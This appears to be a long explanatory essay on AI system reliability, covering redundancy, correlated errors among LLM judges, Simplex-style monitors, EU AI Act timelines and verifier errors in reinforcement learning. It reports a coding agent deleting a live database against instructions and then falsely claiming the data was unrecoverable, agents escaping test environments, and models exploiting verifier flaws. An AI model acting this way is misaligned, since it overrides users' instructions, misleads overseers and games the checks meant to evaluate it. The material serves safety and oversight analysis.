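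The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because the parts interact in complex ways and operators have little time to step in. He also warned that safety devices can cause new accidents by adding parts and interactions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the idea of unavoidable accidents to AI, using scenarios to argue that countries and firms prepared for recurring accidents could gain more from the technology than those that develop it first.

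### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as water in a pressure gauge's housing. It may cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, such as a reading of 2.0 bar when the true pressure is 3.2 bar. A failure occurs when the error reaches whoever relies on the system, for example as a controller's order to close a water main that has not burst. The failure of one part is a fault in the next, so the controller's wrong order becomes a fault in the water network, and a hospital may lose its supply.

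Many faults never cause harm. For example, a gauge stuck at 3.2 bar is harmless as long as the pressure is 3.2 bar. A designer can interrupt the sequence that leads to harm at any point, by keeping water out of the housing, rejecting the reading, blocking the order or giving the hospital a reserve tank.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for these chains before anyone builds the system. Analysts draw a diagram of who does what, mark each point where a person and a machine exchange information, and ask how the exchange could go wrong. They then trace each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented example, an AI system recommends landing sequences that air traffic controllers cannot understand in time. The cause may be unusual data or a recommendation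 that keeps changing in response to small differences in the input. The controllers may then ignore the system or accept advice they do not understand.

Some designs amplify an error as it passes along the chain, and others damp it. Suppose the valve controller closes the main below 2.5 bar and reopens it above 2.5. If the pressure reading wobbles between 2.45 and 2.55, the valve keeps opening and closing. Hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for the two actions, can prevent this. For example, if the controller closes the main below 2.4 bar and reopens it only above 2.8, a wobble of 0.1 bar cannot trigger both actions. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing errors along the chain and have not measured whether doing so reduces accidents.

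### Trust in a single sensor

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor. MCAS did not learn from data, but a learned controller can have the same weakness. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

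Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and limits its force so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The comparison makes a false reading less likely to trigger MCAS, and the other changes limit the harm if one does.

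Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS because pilots can fly without it. The valve controller has no equally safe option when two gauges disagree, so its designers have to decide whether they would rather risk a missed burst or a false alarm. Suppose each gauge misses 1 per cent of bursts and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, independently of the others.

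| Rule for closing the main | Bursts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge shows a burst | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two gauges does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two gauges do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two gauges, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A third gauge reduces both.

### Backups that fail together

Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two of the three gauges fail. If each fails 1 per cent of the time, independently, the chance is

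3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent, about 34 times better than a single gauge.

Now suppose that a tenth of each gauge's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a frost that freezes their pipes. Each gauge then fails alone 0.9 per cent of the time, and all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrong vote becomes

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

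or 0.12 per cent, four times as high as before. Most of this comes from common-cause failure, in which several backup parts fail at once for one shared reason. Adding two more gauges and taking a majority of five reduces the total only to about 0.10 per cent, since the frost would freeze those as well. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth, perhaps by insulating the pipes separately, brings it down to 0.04 per cent with the original three gauges.

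Identical software is a common reason that redundant components fail together. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two navigation units running the same program. When a number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

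Having different people write each program helps less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

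AI models from different companies also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. To measure how much nine opinions were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

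effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges cannot raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority vote was right on about 94 per cent of items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

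Choosing a more varied panel did not help. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 votes, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 per cent, below a simple majority vote. It has the same difficulty here as with the two operators who copied the controller's conclusion.

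Some of these items were ambiguous, so the most popular human answer may not always have been right. But even where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o, and Kohli notes that future models may have less similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder form of the same problem, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones, and could not explain the shared errors by model family, prompt style or training seed alone. Better ways to combine the votes may recover part of the loss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a method that allows for shared causes of error and beats majority voting on most benchmarks.

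For the valve controller, a second model reading the same gauge would probably add less protection than a flow meter. A burst usually increases the flow into the damaged pipe, but a faulty pressure gauge leaves the flow unchanged. The two instruments could still fail together if they shared a power supply.

### Learning from untrusted feedback

Microsoft released the Tay chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that it had not prepared for. Some of the worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, so learning from users was not the only problem. Whether Tay was repeating users' words or had learned from them, nothing reliably stopped it from posting abuse.

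Designers can prevent feedback from changing a system's behavior until the change has been tested. The utility might train a new version of the controller on the latest reports while the old one continues to operate the valves. It would then test the new version on bursts that inspectors had confirmed, and run it alongside the old one for a few weeks without connecting it to the valves. If the new version later caused problems, engineers could restore the old one and use records of who filed each report to help find the cause.

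The test on confirmed cases detects large changes more easily than small ones. With 200 confirmed bursts, a controller that misses 1 per cent will miss about 2. If bad feedback raises the rate to 5 per cent, it will miss about 10, which engineers should notice. If the rate rises only to 1.5 per cent, it will miss about 3, and engineers could easily attribute the extra miss to chance.

Limiting how fast a system learns helps with gradual damage. Suppose updates may not move the 2.5 bar closing threshold by more than a total of 0.05 bar a month without an engineer's approval. If operators keep logging real bursts as false alarms, the threshold would take ten months to fall to 2.0 bar, where the controller starts to miss ordinary bursts. That leaves time for an inspection, but the controller will adapt just as slowly to a real change in the network. The limit therefore gives up some of the benefit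 of the continual learning that Stoica and colleagues wanted.

### Decisions that shape their own data

A system can also corrupt its own feedback, because it learns mostly about the places it searches. If it then searches where it has found the most before, an early imbalance can persist or grow.

Predictive policing is the best-known case. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents, although estimates from a health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. This was a simulation, so it did not show what happened in practice.

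Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed the mechanism in 2018 using a model in which each day's patrol goes to a district with a probability equal to its share of past discoveries. The same arithmetic applies to crews searching for leaks. Suppose crews find a leak on 20 per cent of visits to the east and 10 per cent of visits to the west, and the records begin with 10 leaks in each. When the western total reaches 100, the eastern total will be about 1,000. The utility will then send 91 per cent of its crews east, although a split in proportion to the leak rates would send 67 per cent. If the two rates are equal but the records start with 30 leaks in the east and 10 in the west, the expected share of crews going east stays at 75 per cent, however much data the utility collects.

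Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to count discoveries less often in places that get more visits. If a share p of crews goes east, the utility keeps each eastern discovery in the training data with probability 1 − p, and each western one with probability p. The average number it adds per visit is then

- p × 0.20 × (1 − p) for the east
- (1 − p) × 0.10 × p for the west

The first is always twice the second, whatever p is, so the records move towards the true ratio of leaks.

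This correction needs at least some visits to both districts. Similarly, a lender that refuses a whole group of applicants gets no data on whether they would have repaid. If its model predicts that 30 per cent of self-employed applicants will default when the true figure is 5 per cent, and the lender refuses them all, its records will never show the error. The usual solution is to accept a small random sample. Out of 5,000 refusals a year, a 2 per cent sample gives 100 loans, enough to easily tell 5 defaults from 30. At €10,000 per default, the test costs about €50,000 if the model is wrong and €300,000 if it is right.

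A utility can do this more cheaply by sending inspectors to a random sample of the pressure drops that the controller dismissed. It cannot test every decision this way, because nobody would approve randomly closing the hospital's main as a test.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan changes but not make them.

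A barrier in the database protects records even if the agent ignores an instruction like Lemkin's. For example, the agent's account can lack permission to delete live records, or the database can hide deleted records for a week before erasing them. A second approval also helps, as long as it comes from a person or program that doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own actions.

Data recovery specialists use the term "AI resilience" for restoring a system after an agent has deleted or corrupted something, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. Corruption can be harder to repair than deletion because it may go unnoticed until no clean backup remains. If a utility keeps daily backups for 30 days and an agent alters its burst reports for 45 days before anyone notices, every backup contains altered reports.

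Test environments also need barriers. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* reports that in 2026 AI agents escaped environments meant to confine them during tests and broke into the systems of real companies, including Hugging Face.

Physical systems can have barriers that involve no software. If a valve instantly stops water moving at 1 metre per second, the pressure in a stiff pipe rises by roughly 10 bar, which is about three times the normal pressure in the valve example. A controller that slams the valve shut on a false alarm could therefore burst the pipe. A gearbox that takes several minutes to close the valve prevents this whatever command the software sends, though it also lets more water escape when a pipe really has burst.

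### Fallbacks that need what they replace

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. The company had a program for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through. Many of the tools engineers needed for the repair relied on the failed network, and some engineers had to travel to the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours.

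The valve controller could have the same problem. Suppose it runs on a cloud service that is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. Its fallback is an operator with a laptop, whose connection is unavailable equally often. If the two outages are independent, the utility has neither the controller nor the operator for about 30 seconds a year. If both use the same cloud service, it has neither for about nine hours. Those hours may come at a bad time, because a storm that cuts the power can also stop the pumps and disturb the pressure.

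AI can make such dependencies circular. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that power and water systems increasingly rely on AI, which relies on data centres that need power and water. In an extreme case, the valve controller could close a main that cools the data centre it runs on. Pendleton et al. also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes paying for a trained reserve, while acknowledging that such redundancy is inherently inefficient and that markets often fail to provide it.

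A fallback should depend as little as possible on the system it replaces. A train's air brakes, for example, are held off by air pressure and come on when that pressure is lost. A valve on a water main can't simply default to open or closed, because neither position is always safe, so it needs a fallback such as a small local controller with its own battery and gauge. The utility should then test the fallback by disconnecting the main system's cloud service, because any list of dependencies is probably incomplete.

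Maintenance can affect a main system and its backup in the same way. After outages at Microsoft, several banks and US government agencies in November 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* found no sign of a single cause, but attributed some of the outages to a rapid series of security patches for flaws that AI tools had discovered. A utility can reduce the risk of a patch disrupting both systems by patching the backup later, but the backup then stays vulnerable for longer.

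### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can often prove more about a simple controller than about a learned one, although the simple one usually performs worse. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), combines a simple controller with a complex one. The complex controller normally makes the decisions. A monitor tracks the state of the system and switches to the simple controller while it can still prevent harm. Sha cited the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws.

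The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the hospital has a tank that must never fall below 100 cubic metres, and that it uses at most 50 cubic metres an hour. The simple controller can open an emergency connection from the next district, which takes up to two hours to start supplying all the water the hospital needs. If it acts while the tank holds at least

100 + 2 × 50 = 200 cubic metres

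the level cannot fall below 100. Levels of 200 or more are the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. If the monitor checks every 15 minutes, the tank can lose another 12.5 cubic metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when the level falls below 212.5.

Above that level, the learned model can issue any command for the main. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it still holds if the model has learned from false reports or if the utility replaces the model. But the proof depends on the tank gauge, the limit on water use and the emergency connection.

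With this protection, the monitor sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to. Suppose the tank holds 400 cubic metres when the main closes, and the hospital uses only 25 an hour that night. The monitor opens the connection after about 7.5 hours. With an accurate forecast of the hospital's water use, it could have waited for about 9.75 hours, and a crew that needed nine hours to repair the main would have finished in time. Instead, the next district loses pressure unnecessarily. A utility could shorten the two-hour delay by paying for a faster connection.

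Monitors that judge individual decisions can cause many more needless interventions than necessary ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor blocks 99 per cent of dangerous orders but also 2 per cent of sound ones. One dangerous order gets through per 100,000 decisions, but the monitor blocks about 20 sound orders for each dangerous one. Operators may start to override the monitor out of habit.

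The utility also has to build, verify and maintain two controllers and a monitor. Someone must be able to define danger in terms of things the monitor can measure, which is fairly easy for a water tank or an aircraft's height but much harder for a system that writes software or gives medical advice.

### Law and policy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to meet its robustness requirement through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not require redundancy or specify how independent the backups must be. Two identical controllers on one power supply are redundant in some sense, but they give little protection against common-cause failure.

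Article 15 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. It was postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. Providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

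The valve controller would probably count as high-risk because it helps to protect a water supply, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in critical infrastructure does. According to Legal 500, a system in service before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have additional rules. A private utility that installed the controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 15.

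In the United States, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments and businesses use established methods for introducing risky technologies when they adopt AI in infrastructure. They want action before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too expensive. As a precedent, they cite utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It focuses more on attackers who use AI, and recommends stronger basic cybersecurity and the use of AI for defence.

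### Can a monitor catch what nobody foresaw?

A common objection to safety engineering is that a monitor can catch only problems its designers anticipated, while the worst accidents tend to be unexpected. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) raise a related concern in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, arguing that AI in infrastructure struggles when failures cascade beyond the assumptions of its training. They conclude that such systems should have only bounded autonomy. However, the people who set those bounds also have limited foresight.

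The objection is weaker against monitors that detect harm than against those that detect its causes. The tank monitor responds to a low water level whether the reason is a false report, a software bug or an attack, so its designers had to foresee only that the hospital might run out of water. Designers can also list the actions a system may take instead of those it may not. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, even by a method nobody has thought of, but it also cannot make a useful change that nobody thought to allow.

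Other safeguards limit the size of a loss even when its cause is unknown. If the controller may close at most two mains a day without approval, and each needless closure costs €5,000, needless closures cannot cost more than €10,000 a day. The limit would do harm on a day when an earthquake breaks ten mains, so the utility needs a quick way to lift it, which creates another way to make mistakes.

The objection still applies to the assumptions behind each safeguard. If a fire at the hospital raises its water use to 150 cubic metres an hour, a tank holding 212.5 cubic metres will fall below 100 in 45 minutes, long before the emergency connection delivers any water. The hospital would run short even though the monitor worked as designed. Engineers could allow for a fire by switching earlier, but that would cause more needless interventions on ordinary days.

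Some harms may also not affect anything the monitor measures. Closing a main can lower the pressure in nearby pipes enough for dirty groundwater to seep in through cracks. The hospital's tank would stay full, and a monitor that measured only its level would report no problem. Leveson has long argued that many accidents happen this way, through interactions between parts that all work as specified. A water-quality sensor would detect the contamination, but somebody would have to foresee the problem to add one.

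## Whether errors in feedback slow learning or misdirect it

The score that a system learns from can have blind spots, just as the tank monitor does. Suppose the utility counts each of the valve controller's closures as correct unless a customer complains within an hour. If the phone line loses one complaint in twenty at random, the score is slightly too high for every kind of needless closure. If complaints are missing because customers are asleep at 3 a.m., the score might contain the same number of mistakes on the first day, but the controller can raise it by closing mains at night, whether or not a pipe has burst.

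If feedback errors are random, engineers can estimate how common they are and correct for them, or collect more feedback. But if a learner can find an error and repeat it, the error rate changes as the learner does, and earlier estimates soon become inaccurate. This is a reason to protect against the worst case. In Yang and colleagues' tests on preference labels, noise correction worked best against random flips and worst against targeted ones. An attacker had to choose which labels to target in those tests, but a learner can find a verifier's mistakes through ordinary training.

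### Training against a verifier

Most of the evidence comes from language models and a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. It may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests, or ask another AI model for a judgement. A common algorithm, GRPO, then works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
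2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing answer has one of about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

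Verifiers tend to make different mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its Youden index J was about 0.90. An AI judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Test suites often accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program.

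The error rate also depends on what counts as correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to review answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among those with the right final answer, Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26 per cent. A checker that tests only final answers rewards these flawed answers along with the rest.

### Why the sign of J matters

Suppose a verifier accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. On average, correct answers score 0.25 above the overall mean of 0.55 and wrong answers score 0.25 below it, so training favours correct answers despite the errors. If the verifier accepts only 40 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, correct answers score 0.05 below the mean and training makes them rarer.

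Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out in general. Let p be the share of wrong answers, TPR the verifier's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. The average score is

q = TPR − J × p

Correct answers score TPR on average and wrong ones score FPR, so the difference between them is J. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), which makes the difference in advantage J/σ. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

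dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. It enters once because the algorithm needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the model.

Every term on the right except J is positive, except at the extremes of p, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning and its size affects the speed. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If the verifier rejects a quarter of correct answers and accepts a quarter of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and the model's accuracy on a question it gets right half the time improves at half the normal rate. The model does not improve on a question it never gets right, even with a perfect verifier.

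The conclusion that noise affects only the speed of learning holds only under further conditions. Many developers add a penalty for departing from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so noise also lowers the final accuracy. The derivation also assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, an assumption that later experiments challenged.

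### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8 per cent.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
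| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results closely follow the sign of J. They are weaker evidence that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended.

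At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The equation can explain this through σ. For a question that the model gets right 13 per cent of the time, σ is about 0.19 if the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct answers and 0.44 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones, so the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. With only eight answers in a group, the ratio is nearer 1.25. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for late training, but that result implies that rejecting correct answers does more harm. The remaining errors shrink as 1/t² over time t if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

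Larger models can tolerate a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning.

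That collapse may be due more to the training set-up than to Llama. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B, reversing the scores of whole groups of answers. The best validation scores with noise ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 without it. This is weak evidence that Llama is robust, because each noise level had only one run and even the noise-free run finished well below its best score.

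Reversing the verdicts on whole groups also does little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, reversing up to 15 per cent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7. The reason may be the way GRPO calculates advantages. If a model answers a question correctly eight times and the verifier wrongly rejects one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and training pushes hard against it. If the verifier rejects all eight, their scores are equal and they have no effect on training.

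### Errors that a learner can find

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer correctly, and built particular mistakes into this verifier. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model got right after training.

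| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a harmless feature | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a feature linked to bad working | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent right, so training with the last verifier removed most of the ability they had. Three repeat runs gave the same pattern, as did a shorter test on a model with 32 billion parameters.

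Suppose a model uses a proper method to do sums and gets 20 per cent of them right, but the verifier accepts any answer with a certain feature. Proper attempts score 0.2 on average and answers with the feature score 1, so training makes the feature more common. Soon every answer has the feature and scores 1, and the advantages fall to zero. If the feature usually comes with proper working, the model keeps what it has learned so far but stops improving, whereas the model loses its ability to do the sums if the feature usually comes with a bad method.

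Engineers can't foresee this by measuring J at the start. If 5 per cent of wrong answers have the feature at first, J is 0.95, but it falls to zero once they all do. The guarantees for corrupted bandits don't help much either, because they depend on the total corruption, which grows for as long as the model uses the feature.

Egashira and colleagues found two better warning signs. One is how often the feature appears before training. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers with the feature. They trained models on about 60 features. Common features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common features with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training and did no harm.

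A verifier that makes fewer errors can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because its errors pushed them towards consistently over- or underestimating.

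An exploit does less harm when it works unreliably. When the verifier accepted the most damaging feature only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. This is consistent with the scoring, since an exploit that averages 0.5 scores lower than proper attempts once those succeed more than half the time. Switching at random between verifiers with different weaknesses might therefore help, though the experiment did not test that.

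Wrongly rejecting answers caused less trouble, even when the rejection was systematic. When one verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen took longer to train but still learned to add, doing its sums in Chinese.

### Why more monitoring is not enough

Even complete records of the verifier's own verdicts aren't enough for a utility to determine whether the controller has found such an error, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

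Suppose the controller makes two kinds of closure, one by day and one by night, and the verifier accepts both. In one case the day closures are right and the night closures are wrong, and in the other the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same scores in both cases, so the training record is the same. Any change that makes night closures rarer removes mistakes in the first case and correct decisions in the second. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct decisions. This limit also applies to the usual penalty for departing from the starting model.

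A rising score does not show whether errors in feedback are slowing learning or misdirecting it either, because the score can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and the score is the share of answers it accepts. If it accepts 60 per cent of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, 54 per cent of all answers are correct. If acceptance later rises to 80 per cent but two fifths of the accepted answers are wrong, only 48 per cent of all answers are correct.

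The proof is deliberately strict, because the guarantee must hold for every possible division of accepted answers into right and wrong. Engineers usually know more than that, and may know, for example, that closing a main on a night with normal pressure is almost never right. That knowledge comes from outside the verifier, as do audits, in which somebody checks whether some accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues designed a correction that uses audits to push training away from accepted errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, it reduced those errors and made more answers correct.

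### Errors in real verifiers

Many mistakes in working verifiers have turned out to be fairly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi describe a preregistered experiment on coding tests that always accept certain wrong programs. They found that the faulty tests raised the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on unseen problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs also did not grow over 800 training steps. This may be because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is no use on the next, so the model has no general habit to learn.

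Wrong answer keys can do more harm if they contain the learner's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct reference answers with a model's wrong ones. This lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were replaced, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. (About 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong replacements were in fact right.) The model seldom gives an arbitrary wrong answer that matches the key, so such a key mostly results in withheld rewards, whereas a key containing the model's usual mistake leads to that mistake being rewarded. Operators who copy the valve controller's conclusion into their reports would reward its mistakes in the same way.

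Other natural errors have led to training collapse. In one study in the survey, five of ten training runs failed after the model found outputs that an AI judge wrongly accepted. Checkers that are ordinary programs can be vulnerable too. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find the rule behind the given examples, but the checker tested only whether the model labelled those examples correctly. From about step 250, the score kept rising while true performance stalled.

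Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the learner can find and reproduce them. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between studies that report imperfect verifiers are good enough and studies that report noisy data is destructive. The first group mostly flipped verdicts at random, while the second used wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

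Researchers often decide whether an error was exploitable after seeing what happened, which weakens the explanation. Unless they can predict exploitability beforehand, the theory fits almost any result. They could use conditional advantage and starting frequency to predict it, but so far the evidence for these measures comes from one arithmetic task.

### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, researchers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A verifier that assigns rewards at random has a J of zero, so the model should not have improved. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled.

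The original researchers attributed the gain to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. They argued that clipping strengthens a model's existing habits, and this model has a useful habit of reasoning in computer code. Another group replied that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, improve anyway.

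*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination: the model had probably seen the test questions. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse, and on a new benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also suggests that a mismatch between training and test set-ups made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low.

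*Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers another explanation, that unreliable rewards help when a model is already well suited to a task. Reasoning in code can't explain every case, because Llama almost never did it and also gained from unreliable rewards on two types of logic puzzle.

The dispute casts some doubt on Lv and colleagues' result, which also came from a Qwen model on MATH-500. But when they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn. Memorised answers alone therefore can't explain the 72 per cent it reached when they reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. In other studies, a benchmark gain is weak evidence of the feedback's quality unless the researchers also train a model on random rewards and compare the results.

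### What the remedies achieved

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted loss correction to RLVR in two ways. One of them, the backward correction, works like Natarajan and colleagues' method but corrects scores instead of losses. It has to be applied after GRPO's own rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

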